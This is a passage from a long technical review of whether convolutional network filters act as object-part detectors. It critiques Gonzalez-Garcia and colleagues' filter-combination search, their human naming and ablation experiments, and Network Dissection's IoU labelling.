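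The sets selected for different parts also had some filters in common. Layer-5 filter 236, for instance, responds to the legs of cows, sheep and horses, and another filter responds to the wheels of cars, bicycles and buses. Such filters also score well on the corresponding part in each class, which makes it more plausible that they respond to legs or wheels in general rather than having been selected by chance for one class. This doesn't entirely rule out that the way the images were cropped contributes to the scores, since legs and wheels are near the bottom of the picture in all of these classes.

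### 34 parts or 71

The authors counted a part as emerging in the network if its best layer-5 filter combination had an AP above 30. Of the 105 parts, 34 met this threshold.

They called the threshold "rather generous", and it is. A detector that finds 60% of all wheels, with one false alarm for every hit throughout its ranked list, has an AP of 30. A detector that fired on most wheels and little else would score much higher. They concluded that the combinations cover some parts well but are "weak part detectors" because they also fire elsewhere.

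In the published layer-5 table, a single filter scores above the threshold of 30 on 12 of the 46 parts. Five more parts pass only when filters are combined: aeroplane bodies, horse legs, and the heads of birds, cows and sheep. Bird heads (30.3) barely pass, as does human hair (30.6), which needs only one filter. Horse heads (27.7) and cow muzzles (26.2) narrowly miss. A threshold of 25 or 35 would change the number of parts that pass, but not the overall conclusion.

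The total also depends on which parts are on the list. In the first version of the paper, 34 of 123 parts passed. The later version left out very small and very rare parts, and 34 of the remaining 105 passed. The share of parts that emerge therefore rose from 28% to 32% without any change in the network.

The result looks much better when judged on recall alone, as the combination finds more than half of all instances for 71 of the 105 parts. Gonzalez-Garcia also went down the ranked list of detections and computed the precision at each level of recall. For some parts, such as bicycle wheels, dogs' heads and car doors, the combination found as many as 80% of the instances, far more than any of the three best single filters, and had fewer false alarms near the top of the list.

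The two criteria can give very different results for the same part, as they do for car doors. The combination finds up to 80% of car doors, so they count as covered, but its AP is only 24.0, so they do not count as emerged. It also detects doors in many places where there are none.

The recall criterion is easy to satisfy because even weak peaks count as detections, so adding a filter can add boxes to the picture but never remove them. With about 19 filters, each with a regressor that has learned the part's usual size and position, some box will often land on the part. The figure of 71 is therefore weak evidence that the filters can tell a part from its surroundings. It does show that the problem for many parts is false alarms, while others, such as cats' eyes and horses' ears, also have low recall.

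An AP of 30 should also be judged against the difficulty of the task. In a later experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia trained an AlexNet-based detector directly on labels for the same 105 parts. It scored 22.1 mAP on held-out photographs, or 24.5 with box regression, while the same kind of detector scored 48.5 when trained to find whole objects. These scores are not comparable with the 24.2 of the filter combinations, because the trained detector had to search whole photographs it had never seen and needed an IoU above 0.5 rather than 0.4. But even a network trained on part labels scored far below 100, so some of the failures must be due to the parts being hard for this kind of network to detect.

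### The same search on other networks

The main network had learned from boxes around whole objects, which might have encouraged it to learn parts. To find out, the authors ran the same search on five other networks. The scores are mAP for the filter combinations, and for VGG-16 they come from the last layer of each of its final three blocks:

| Network | Learned from | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
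|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, box-trained | ImageNet labels, then object boxes | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, plain classifier | ImageNet labels | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet, scene classifier | scene labels | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet, boxes only | object boxes | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16, box-trained | ImageNet labels, then object boxes | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16, plain classifier | ImageNet labels | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

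Training with boxes makes little difference for AlexNet. The plain classifier, which learned only from the name of the object in each photograph, scored 23.2 in layer 5, one point below the box-trained network, and scored slightly higher than it in layers 3 and 4. Part of the one-point gap may exist because the box-trained network had learned from the same crops used for scoring. Most of what the search found in the main network must therefore come from ordinary image classification.

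The scene classifier learned from 2.5 million photographs in 205 categories of place, such as "beach". Its layer 5 scored 18.1, and its score hardly rose from layer to layer, unlike in the other networks. Water and sky are often enough to recognise a beach, so training is less likely to produce filters for wheels or heads. The paper's conclusion is that a network learns parts to the degree that it needs them for its task. The scores fit that conclusion, but the scene classifier was also tested on unfamiliar input, tight crops of single objects, after learning from whole scenes.

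The boxes-only AlexNet was trained from random weights on PASCAL VOC alone, which is probably too small to train such a network well. Its training data included the crops used in the test, along with their boxes. It still scored six points lower than the main network, so training on the test images is not enough to produce a high score.

The effect of depth is less clear. The first version of the paper compared only three networks and concluded that neither the kind of training nor the depth of the network made much difference. The version with six networks found that parts emerge more strongly in the box-trained VGG-16, at 26.1. It attributed this to better object recognition rather than depth, because the plain VGG-16 is just as deep but scored only 22.1. However, better recognition does not explain why the plain VGG-16 scored lower than the plain AlexNet, even though it is the better classifier.

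Another complication is that the last layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters, twice as many as AlexNet's layer 5. This gives the search many more sets to choose from, which tends to raise the best score. A difference of two points between networks is too small to support much of a conclusion about depth.

### The number of filters selected is not the number needed

The average layer-5 combination has about 19 filters. The fitness function has no penalty for size, so this average is not evidence of how many filters the network uses to represent a part.

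In the example with four wheels, suppose filter D has only two detections, both misses, with activations of 1 and 0.5. They would rank below the last hit, where misses don't change the AP, so A, B and D together score 92, the same as A and B alone. If a mutation adds D to the set, selection won't favor removing it. Filters like this can accumulate over 100 generations.

The published scores suggest that nearly all of the filters selected by the search were superfluous in at least two cases. It chose 45 filters for cows' torsos in layer 2 and 46 for bicycle chainwheels in layer 3, each with a gain of 0.0 over the best single filter. According to *Semi-supervised Wrapper Feature Selection by Modeling Imperfect Labels* (2019), genetic algorithms in general usually select more features than necessary because children inherit features at random, regardless of their importance.

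Layer 5 gains more than layer 4 from combinations (5.2 points against 3.3) and uses fewer filters on average (18.8 against 24.6). Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take this as further evidence that filters in higher layers represent parts better. But layer 5 has only 256 filters, while layer 4 has 384, so the search selected 7.3% of the filters in layer 5 and 6.4% in layer 4. The share is between 6% and 8% in all five layers, including layer 1, where the filters match little more than edges. The average size of a set may therefore depend more on the number of filters available and the settings of the search than on how the network represents parts.

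The search could penalise larger sets, for instance by maximising the AP minus 0.1 points for each filter. The 45 filters for cows' torsos would then score 4.4 points less than the best single filter, so the search would select the single filter. The 49 filters for aeroplanes' bodies would still outscore the best single filter, with a gain of 17.0 points against an extra penalty of 4.8, although a smaller set might do nearly as well. The result would depend on the chosen penalty, which is arbitrary. Another option is to remove filters from the finished set one by one for as long as the AP doesn't drop. Either method would give a more meaningful number of filters than the published one.

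### Ten runs with the same result

A genetic algorithm depends on chance, so different runs can give different results. Ten runs of the layer-5 search for car wheels, each with a different random starting point, gave a mean AP of 39.42 with a standard deviation of only 0.03. The number of filters varied more, averaging 16 with a standard deviation of 2.7.

The AP for car wheels therefore doesn't depend on luck in the search. The number of selected filters varies between runs, which suggests that many different sets do equally well, as would be expected if some filters in each set make no difference. So the filters selected in any one run shouldn't be taken as the definitive set of car-wheel filters.

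Ten runs that agree do not prove that 39.4 is the highest possible AP. All ten used the same operations and started from small random sets, so they could have missed the same better combination. Car wheels may also be an easier case than most. The best single filter already scores 35.4 on them, so the combination adds only four points, compared with 17 for cows' heads.

A related problem gives some evidence of how much such searches miss. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) searches for the combination of labelled concepts, such as "(table OR sink) AND white", that best matches the places where a single filter fires. The usual method, beam search, builds a formula step by step and keeps only a few of the best candidates at each step. The paper introduces an algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula of limited length, and uses it to check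 how often beam search misses that formula.

Beam search missed the best formula for 23% of AlexNet's filters (9% and 39% for two newer networks). Where it missed, its formulas scored only slightly lower, with an average IoU of 0.046 compared with 0.049 for the best formulas. But in 93% of AlexNet's misses, the best formula involved different concepts. If the genetic algorithm behaves similarly, its APs are close to the best possible, but its lists of filters are much less dependable. This is only an analogy, because the two cases differ in both the search method and what is being searched for.

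A greedy search would be an obvious alternative. It starts with the best single filter, repeatedly adds whichever other filter raises the AP most, and stops when none raises it. Building a set of 19 filters this way takes about 5,000 evaluations, a quarter as many as the genetic algorithm used. The result doesn't depend on chance, can't be worse than the best single filter, and shows how much each filter raised the AP when it was added.

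The weakness of greedy search is that it can't undo an early choice. Suppose one filter finds three of four wheels, but its second-ranked detection is a false alarm, for an AP of 60. Two other filters find two different wheels each, with no false alarms, and score 50 each. Greedy search starts with the first filter and keeps its false alarm, although the other two would score 100 together. *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size* (Reunanen, 2004) describes a variant that fixes this by trying to remove each current member after every addition. If this variant and the genetic algorithm reached about the same AP for most parts, we would have more reason to believe that neither was missing much better combinations. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that other search methods could replace theirs, but the only alternative they report is TopFilters.

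### Choosing and scoring on the same images

A more serious problem is that the search chose each set by its AP on the same photographs used for the reported scores. The single filters were chosen this way too, but from at most 384 filters for each part. With 20,000 attempts, a search is much more likely to find sets that do well partly by coincidence.

Reunanen measured the size of this effect on a standard dataset with 40 features, using greedy search on 1,000 examples to find the subset that made a simple classifier most accurate. The best subset had 12 features and, according to the scores from the search, raised accuracy from about 74% with all 40 features to over 79%. But on 4,000 examples not used in the search, it was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full set. The search had used cross-validation, which always tests a classifier on examples it hasn't learned from. This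 didn't prevent the problem, because the search kept trying subsets until one happened to get a good cross-validation score.

The apparent gain was most misleading when data was scarce. With a sixteenth as many examples, it averaged 22 points, while the real difference was at most about 3. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) extends the warning to any method that picks a model by optimising a score over a finite sample, which includes the genetic algorithm.

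The same risk applies to rare parts here. With only 11 labelled examples, one more hit can raise the AP by up to 9 points, and one of the 256 filters could easily hit a missed example by chance.

Selection on the scoring images also complicates the comparison with TopFilters, because the genetic algorithm tried thousands of sets for each part and TopFilters tried one. Reunanen (2003), in *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods*, found that scores from an intensive search can't be used to compare two search methods fairly, and that some published claims that more exhaustive searches were better did not hold up on independent data. Part of the gap between 24.2 and 18.8 could therefore be an artefact of this selection. For datasets with many features and few examples, *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size* recommends ranking the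 features and taking the top few, which is essentially what TopFilters does. TopFilters might be the safer choice for a part with a dozen examples, although it tends to pick filters that duplicate each other.

Switching to greedy search wouldn't solve this problem, since Reunanen's example used greedy search. *Feature Selection Tutorial with Python Examples* (2021) lists overfitting as a known problem of all methods that pick features by testing subsets, whether exhaustive, greedy or random. A size penalty would reduce overfitting somewhat by excluding filters that contribute only one or two lucky hits. The proper remedy is to fit the regressors and choose the filters on one set of photographs and compute the reported AP on another. PASCAL-Part's labelled validation set would have worked for this, and Gonzalez-Garcia later used it to test the detector trained on part labels.

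With held-out scoring, the count of 34 detected parts might fall slightly. People's hair and birds' heads would fall below the threshold if they lost a single point, while cats' heads, at 59.1, are far above it. The parts that failed would hardly be affected. An incomplete search and the crude ranking of raw activations may have kept some scores too low, but the best set found for cats' tails has an AP of only 6.1, even on the images used to select it. A better search would have to find a set that scores five times as high for cats' tails to count as detected.

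## Asking people to name filters, and removing filters and parts

The count of 34 parts doesn't show whether some filters detect parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, such as door handles, or whether the network uses its part detectors to recognise objects. In the second half of their study, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked people to name what each filter responds to, then switched off filters and covered up parts to see how far the network's scores fell.

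### Naming what a filter responds to

The naming experiment used the 256 layer-5 filters of the box-trained AlexNet and the same 16 object classes. For each filter and class, an annotator saw the ten pictures of that class in which the filter fired most strongly. A dark shade covered each picture except where the filter was active, and a green square marked the peak. The annotator decided whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten pictures. The possible answers were a part, background, something else, no common concept, and "not sure". An annotator who found a concept also typed a name for it, such as "horse hoof".

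This came to 4,096 questions. Two expert annotators took half of the classes each, plus one class from the other's half as a check.

In an average class, 7% of the filters (about 18) matched a part, and 3% matched background such as grass, road or sky. Another 10% matched something else, most often a colour or texture, but also a piece of a part, a group of parts, or a region half on the object and half off it. For 78% of the filters, the annotators found no common concept.

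Each question concerned one class, and a filter that detects bus windows need not respond consistently to anything in images of cats, so the 78% doesn't mean that three quarters of the layer is uninterpretable. With 18 matches per class, there are about 288 matches over the 16 classes, which could involve anywhere from about 20 filters to all 256. The published averages don't show how many.

On the shared classes, the annotators gave the same type of answer to 79% of the questions, though they did not necessarily type the same name. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because "no common concept" was the right answer most of the time. Two people answering at random in the proportions above would agree on about 62% of questions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.45 on these figures, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure of 7% therefore depends a fair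 amount on who was judging.

### Why people find 59 parts and AP finds 34

Of the 105 labelled parts, 59 emerged according to the annotators and 34 according to AP, with 24 on both lists. The ten that emerged according to AP alone are four animal torsos, four of the viewpoint-like labels for sides of vehicles, the stern of an aeroplane and the body of a bottle. People tend to call a filter that fires on a cow's torso "belly" or "back".

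The crop and the regressor probably account for much of the AP for torsos and bottle bodies. Annotators did not name these parts, which is another reason to doubt the scores.

The other 35 parts passed only the annotators' test, which is much easier. It uses ten pictures per class, and up to three may be wrong. Suppose a class has 1,000 labelled wheels and a filter fires on wheels in seven of its top ten pictures. The filter passes even if it misses all the other wheels, though seven hits out of 1,000 would add at most 0.7 points to its AP. The annotators also didn't require a box that fits the part, whereas AP requires an IoU of 0.4.

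So the figure of 59 is evidence that many parts have a filter whose strongest activations fall on them, but it is weak evidence that those filters fire on most instances of their part and on little else.

The annotators also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label. Five belong to bicycles, including the spokes, hub and tyre, and four to bottles, including the neck and base. Others include a car's grille and a train's headlight. Door handles, the paper's example of a missing label, are not among them. The extra parts suggest that the network sometimes divides objects more finely than the dataset does.

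### A filter for wheels, legs and paws

Some filters matched the same kind of part in several classes, but others did not. One filter fired on car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. Researchers call a filter polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

Neither of the study's tests would reveal that such a filter doesn't distinguish wheels from paws. Each naming question covers one class, so the filter can count as a wheel filter for cars, a leg filter for cows and a paw filter for cats. The AP test likewise checks for car wheels only inside crops of cars.

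Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the filter may be responding to some "higher order stimulus" that people don't notice. One candidate is the place where an object meets the ground, since wheels, legs and paws all end there. If so, the filter isn't polysemantic, because the annotators used three names for one thing that has no common name. The published experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Pasting wheels into the upper half of a picture would be a simple first test.

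A more general risk of naming a filter after the area where it is active is that the area may not contain what activated it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this in a vision transformer, a network that mixes information from across the whole picture. They traced the activations of learned features back to the image patches that caused them. In one late layer, about 14% of the features they inspected were most active somewhere other than the patches responsible. One feature was most active on an empty patch of floor, but a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. A convolutional filter is less prone to this because nothing outside its receptive field can affect it. In AlexNet's layer 5, however, the receptive field is wide enough that a filter that highlights a wheel could be responding to something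 next to it.

### Switching filters off

To find out which filters the network needs, the authors removed them one at a time. They set a filter's whole feature map to zero, left everything else alone, and ran the pictures of a class through the network again. The filter's importance for that class is the average fall in the class score:

δⱼ = (1/|I|) Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢʲ)

Here I is the set of pictures of the class, sᵢ is the network's score for the class on picture i, and sᵢʲ is the score on the same picture with filter j set to zero. They called a filter discriminative for a class if its δ was more than twice the standard deviation of δ over all 256 filters.

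An average class had only nine discriminative filters, and cars had seven. The threshold alone doesn't prove much. If all 256 values were noise in a bell curve around zero, about six filters would still pass. The better evidence comes from removing filters together:

| Filters removed | Average fall in class score | Score left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.2 |
| The 9 or so discriminative filters | 48.6 | 20.6 |
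| The other 247 or so | 28.8 | 40.4 |

Removing the nine filters lowered the score more than removing the other 247, which would be very unlikely if the nine had been chosen from noise. The two drops add up to 77.4, more than the original score, so they can't be read as each group's share of it. The layers above combine the filters nonlinearly, and how much one filter matters depends on which others are present. Removing the other 247 still lowers the score by over 40%, so the network doesn't recognise a class from nine filters alone.

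The authors then looked up what the annotators had made of the discriminative filters:

| Annotators' answer | All filters | Discriminative filters |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else | 10% | 30% |
| No common concept | 78% | 18% |

About four of the nine discriminative filters for a class match a part. The paper suggests that the filters that matter most are also the most likely to look like part detectors, which may explain why earlier researchers, judging by eye, believed that parts emerge more widely than they do.

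Annotators matched about 18 filters per class to a part, but only about four of these are discriminative. Removing any one of the other 14 made little difference to the score. A match still raises the chance that a filter is discriminative, from about 1 in 28 to 1 in 5.

Some of the jump from 7% to 40% may also come from differences in how strongly the filters fire. A filter that hardly fires on cats can't affect the score for cats, and its ten strongest cat pictures probably have little in common. Comparing discriminative filters only with others that fire equally strongly on the class would show how much of the difference remains.

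The discriminative filters fire in different places for different classes. For bicycles they fire on the wheels, and some respond mainly to a piece of the wheel, such as its bottom edge. For cats they fire mostly on the head, for horses more often on the body and legs, and for cars all over the vehicle. One bird filter covers both the wing and the tail. There are 105 discriminative filters across all 16 classes (by coincidence the same as the number of parts), so most matter for only one or two classes.

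### Covering up parts

The authors measured the importance of a part in the same way. They used the outlines in PASCAL-Part to blank out every pixel of the part, and averaged the fall in the class score over all pictures containing the part. In the formula, j now stands for a part, and sᵢʲ is the score with that part blanked out.

The wheel was the only part that mattered much for bicycles. The doors and wheels mattered for cars, and the windows for buses. Torsos were important for horses and cows, but less so for cats and dogs. The paper suggests that the network had less chance to learn pets' torsos and buses' wheels because photographs of pets are often close-ups that leave out the body, and the wheels of buses are often hidden. It also notes that dogs' torsos vary more with breed than horses' torsos do.

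Blanking out a part still leaves evidence of it. As the authors point out, the outline of the hole remains, and a wheel-shaped hole is a clue that there was a wheel. The hole itself can also distort a network's predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of photographs and found that the predictions of a ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were covered first. The predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which resemble the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the picture covered, they were mostly unrelated to the object.

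Their main test used scattered squares, whereas a blanked-out part is usually a single patch, so blanking out a part may have affected AlexNet less, though the effect would still tend to grow with the area covered. Some of the fall in score after blanking out a horse's torso may simply be due to the large hole in the middle of the horse. Blanking out a random patch of the same size on the same animal would have been a useful control, but the study doesn't report one.

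Later researchers have found ways to remove things from an image without leaving a hole. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of artificial birds whose parts can be removed individually. The resulting change in the network's output gives an estimate of each part's importance. *LINE* (2026), a paper on naming filters automatically, checked its labels by using a generative model to paint objects out of real photographs. Removing a volcano brought the activation of the "volcano" neuron in a ResNet-50 almost to zero, and the same happened with a neuron for steam trains. This is better evidence for a label than the pictures that activate the neuron most, because it shows that the neuron's response depends on the thing named. However, these were two chosen examples, and both involved whole objects rather than parts.

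### Does the network learn the parts it needs?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compared the effect of blanking out each part with the AP of its best filter combination. Across the 105 parts, the two had a correlation of 0.65, so the parts that matter most for recognition also tend to have the best detectors. Many researchers had assumed this, and the team wrote that their evaluation "turns this assumption into a fact".

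The correlation of 0.65 between a part's effect on the score and its AP may be mostly due to the part's size relative to the object. Size has a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on the score and 0.7 with AP, so if the two were related only through size, they would still have a correlation of about 0.87 × 0.7, or 0.61.

A partial correlation makes this exact. It measures how closely two quantities are related among cases with the same value of a third. The authors did not publish one, but it can be calculated from their three correlations. With E for the effect on the score, A for AP and S for size:

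r(E, A given S) = (0.65 − 0.87 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.041 / 0.352 ≈ 0.12

Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere between −0.04 and 0.24. With 105 parts, a partial correlation must be about 0.19 to be clearly distinguishable from zero. By contrast, the partial correlation of effect and size, given AP, is about 0.76.

Once part size is taken into account, these correlations provide almost no evidence that useful parts emerge more than others. Large parts score well on both measures, possibly for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. A large box is easier to place with an IoU of 0.4, and removing a large part from the image hurts classification more.

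They don't refute the claim either. Size and effect are so closely related that the data contain few large but useless parts or small but essential ones, which are the parts that would decide the question. The calculation also assumes that the relationships are roughly linear. The authors explain the high APs of three fairly small parts, the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and people's heads, by their usefulness. That is plausible, particularly for bicycles, where no other part matters much, but three parts chosen because they stand out are weak evidence. The low scores of the network trained on scenes, a task for which wheels and heads are less useful, are probably better support for the idea that a network learns the parts useful for its task.

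### Do selective filters matter?

In 2018, two groups reached apparently opposite conclusions about removing single filters. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, wanted to know whether filters that respond mostly to one class are especially important. They measured this with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

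Here μ₁ is the filter's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average activation on all other classes. A filter that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, while a filter that activates only on cats has a selectivity of 1.

They then set filters to zero and measured the damage to the network's performance over all classes together. Highly selective filters were no more important than the rest. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, selectivity and importance were negatively correlated (−0.428), but nearly all of that came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The researchers warned that trying to understand networks through their most selective filters "may be misleading".

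Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they removed a layer-5 filter that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. More than half of the filters in the layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed.

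The two sets of results are compatible. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, too little to notice. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also measured each class separately, so it is not surprising that their study of parts found an average of nine discriminative filters per class.

With 200 test pictures per class, accuracy on a class can shift by a few points by chance, so the worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some loss. Chance can't easily account for a loss of 50 points, but Zhou and colleagues also tested for it by removing random mixtures of filters. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed real filters.

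This dispute bears less on parts than it might seem to, since a filter can be an excellent part detector without being selective for a class. A filter that responds to the wheels of cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes, for example, would have a low selectivity index. Morcos and colleagues said that they had not measured selectivity for features, and that their results might not extend to it. The most relevant case comes from Zhou and colleagues, who removed a wheel filter from an AlexNet trained on ordinary objects. Wheels were important parts of the objects in the three classes whose accuracy fell most. For that filter, there is evidence both that it responds to wheels and that the network uses the response. However, it is a single filter, which Zhou and colleagues selected as an illustration and identified as a wheel filter from the pictures that activated it most strongly.

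### Later removal tests

Removing one filter at a time can make it look less important than it is. If two filters both detect wheels, the network may work without either one but not without both. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raised this objection in *Selectivity considered harmful*, and added that removing a filter shows only how its loss affects a network that was trained with it. They instead trained networks with a penalty for class-selective filters. In one network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and in another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Networks evidently don't need class-selective filters to work well, though an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

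The effect of removing selective filters also depends on the layer. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed growing numbers of filters from a ResNet-50, either starting with the most class-selective or in random order. In the early and middle layers, random removal did more damage. In the last block of layers, removing the most selective filters first did more damage throughout training. Part detectors are more common in the upper layers, so the results for those layers are more relevant here.

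Removing filters in groups avoids the problem of duplicates. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this in a VGG-16 trained on places. They used the training pictures to rank the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer by how much each mattered to a class, then measured the loss of accuracy on other pictures. The study of parts did not take this precaution of using separate pictures. The network had to tell the class from everything else, so guessing would score 50%.

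For ski resorts, the four most important filters responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. When the researchers kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%. Averaged over all 365 classes, accuracy after removing the top 20 was 53.0%, close to chance.

This fits the earlier finding that a class depends heavily on a few filters. Many of the important filters here also match something people can name, but most of those things are whole objects in a scene. Bau and colleagues also found that filters that matter to many classes are easier to interpret than filters that matter to only one. One would expect this if the clearest filters detect components that classes share, such as trees or wheels.

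All of these researchers except Zhou and colleagues chose filters by their importance or by their preference for a class. To test whether a network uses its part detectors, a researcher could choose filters by the part they respond to, remove them all, and see which classes the network recognizes less well. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) came close to this in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, using an AlexNet trained without labels. They selected the units that respond most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and set each group to zero in turn. Each group's removal affected different classes, and the average correlation between the loss patterns of two groups across 1,000 classes was only 0.02. The same procedure would work for wheels or legs, with part labels from PASCAL-Part. If removing every wheel filter reduced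 accuracy on cars and bicycles much more than on cows, the network would be using its wheel detectors.

Such a test would still need to allow for filters that count against a class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each filter in a ResNet-50 contributes to the final score, which depends on how strongly the filter fires and on how the layers above use its output. Some filters fire strongly and lower the score. Disabling a class also took fewer removals when filters were chosen by their contributions rather than their activations. A filter that fires on every wheel might therefore serve mainly as evidence that the object is not a cow. In the study of parts, its δ for cows would be zero or negative, so that study's threshold, which selects only filters whose removal causes a large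 fall in the score, would exclude it.

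## Matching filters to labelled regions, and rotating the layer

Naming the layer-5 filters of a single AlexNet by hand took 4,096 judgements. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the job by comparing where each filter fires with outlines that people had already drawn around objects, parts, textures and other things. Each filter gets the name of the region it matches best. Because this needs no new judgements, they could score about two dozen networks and test whether random mixtures of filters match the labels as well as single filters do.

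### From activations to a label

The outlines come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues built from five older ones, including PASCAL-Part. It covers 1,197 concepts, 234 of them parts. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Cats' legs and horses' legs share the label "leg", whereas Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues treated them as separate parts.

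For each filter, the method collects the activations at every position in every image and finds the level T that only 0.5% of them exceed. AlexNet's layer 5 has 169 positions per image, so fewer than one position per image passes on average. The method then enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, interpolating between grid points, and marks the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. If M is the set of marked pixels and L the set of pixels labelled with a concept, the filter's score for that concept is

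IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

with both sums taken over the images. (For a part, only images with labelled parts count.) A filter is a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, and if it passes for several concepts, it takes the name of the best one. A layer's overall score is the number of different concepts its filters detect.

This test is harder than the AP test in some ways. The images aren't cropped to one object, and all the classes are pooled, so a wheel filter loses points if it also fires on cats' paws. There is also no regressor to move the response onto the part. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an expanded version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that some filters may lose points because they respond slightly off-centre.

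### What an IoU of 0.04 means

This threshold isn't directly comparable to the 0.4 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues required of a box, which is ten times higher, because they compared one detection with one part. In Network Dissection, every missed part in the dataset counts against the filter, so a filter that covers one wheel perfectly and misses three others of the same size has an IoU of 0.25.

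Even so, 0.04 is very low. Two regions of 100 pixels each reach it by sharing 8 pixels. More generally, let P be the share of marked pixels that lie on the concept, and R the share of the concept's pixels that the filter marks. Then

1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1

If half of a filter's marked pixels are on wheels, it reaches the threshold by covering 4.2% of all wheel pixels. The filter could be marking a small spot on every wheel or all of one wheel in 24, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases.

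Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. He points out that even the best examples in the original paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and that only a small fraction of the filters in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, meet the threshold. About three quarters of Broden's concepts have no matching filter, and as many as 37 filters match "airplane".

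This is a fair criticism of the word "detector", but the low values are partly a result of the method. Every filter marks about 0.5% of the positions, however common its concept is. If a part covers 0.1% of the pixels, a filter that marks all of it must also mark four times as much area elsewhere, so its IoU can't exceed 0.2. If a concept covers 2%, the limit is 0.25. Both limits assume that the filter fires as often in the images that count for the concept as in the rest. A filter that fires at random should have an IoU below 0.005 for any concept. A score of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times what chance would give, although picking the best of 1,197 concepts makes lucky matches more likely.

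If a filter passes the threshold, its strongest activations fall on a concept much more often than chance would predict, but it may not find most instances of that concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many detectors each network has, but not how the networks rank. The threshold is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but poor for deciding whether a given filter is a part detector.

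The method also ignores the other 99.5% of activations, though including more of them can change a filter's label. Zhou and colleagues examined two filters, one labelled as a detector for paintings and the other for horses. When they included weaker activations, the best label for both became "brown", which a user would not guess from the original labels.

Freiesleben also objects that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the filter's response. By his definition, a filter represents a concept only if it fires on the concept and removing the filter takes away the concept's role in the network's predictions. He considers the removal results weak, because removing one filter usually lowers accuracy on a class by only a few points, and he expects that removing all 37 aeroplane filters would do little harm. This expectation is a guess, and it looks doubtful given the later VGG-16 experiment,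 in which removing a class's 20 most important filters brought accuracy close to chance.

### Checking the labels with people

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on scenes. Online workers had already written short descriptions of its filters for the 2015 study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues. Other workers then judged whether the descriptions were valid, and 194 of the 256 layer-5 filters counted as interpretable. For each of these filters, raters looked at 15 highlighted patches and said whether a given phrase described most of them, without knowing whether a person or the program had written the phrase.

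Raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels. Zhou and colleagues broke the results down by type of concept:

| Type | Filters | Human description accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
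| All | 194 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are useful, though not as good as a person's. For parts, the difference between 88% and 75% is only two filters. As in the earlier naming experiments, the raters judged only the top patches.

### Why one study finds 194 filters and another finds 7%

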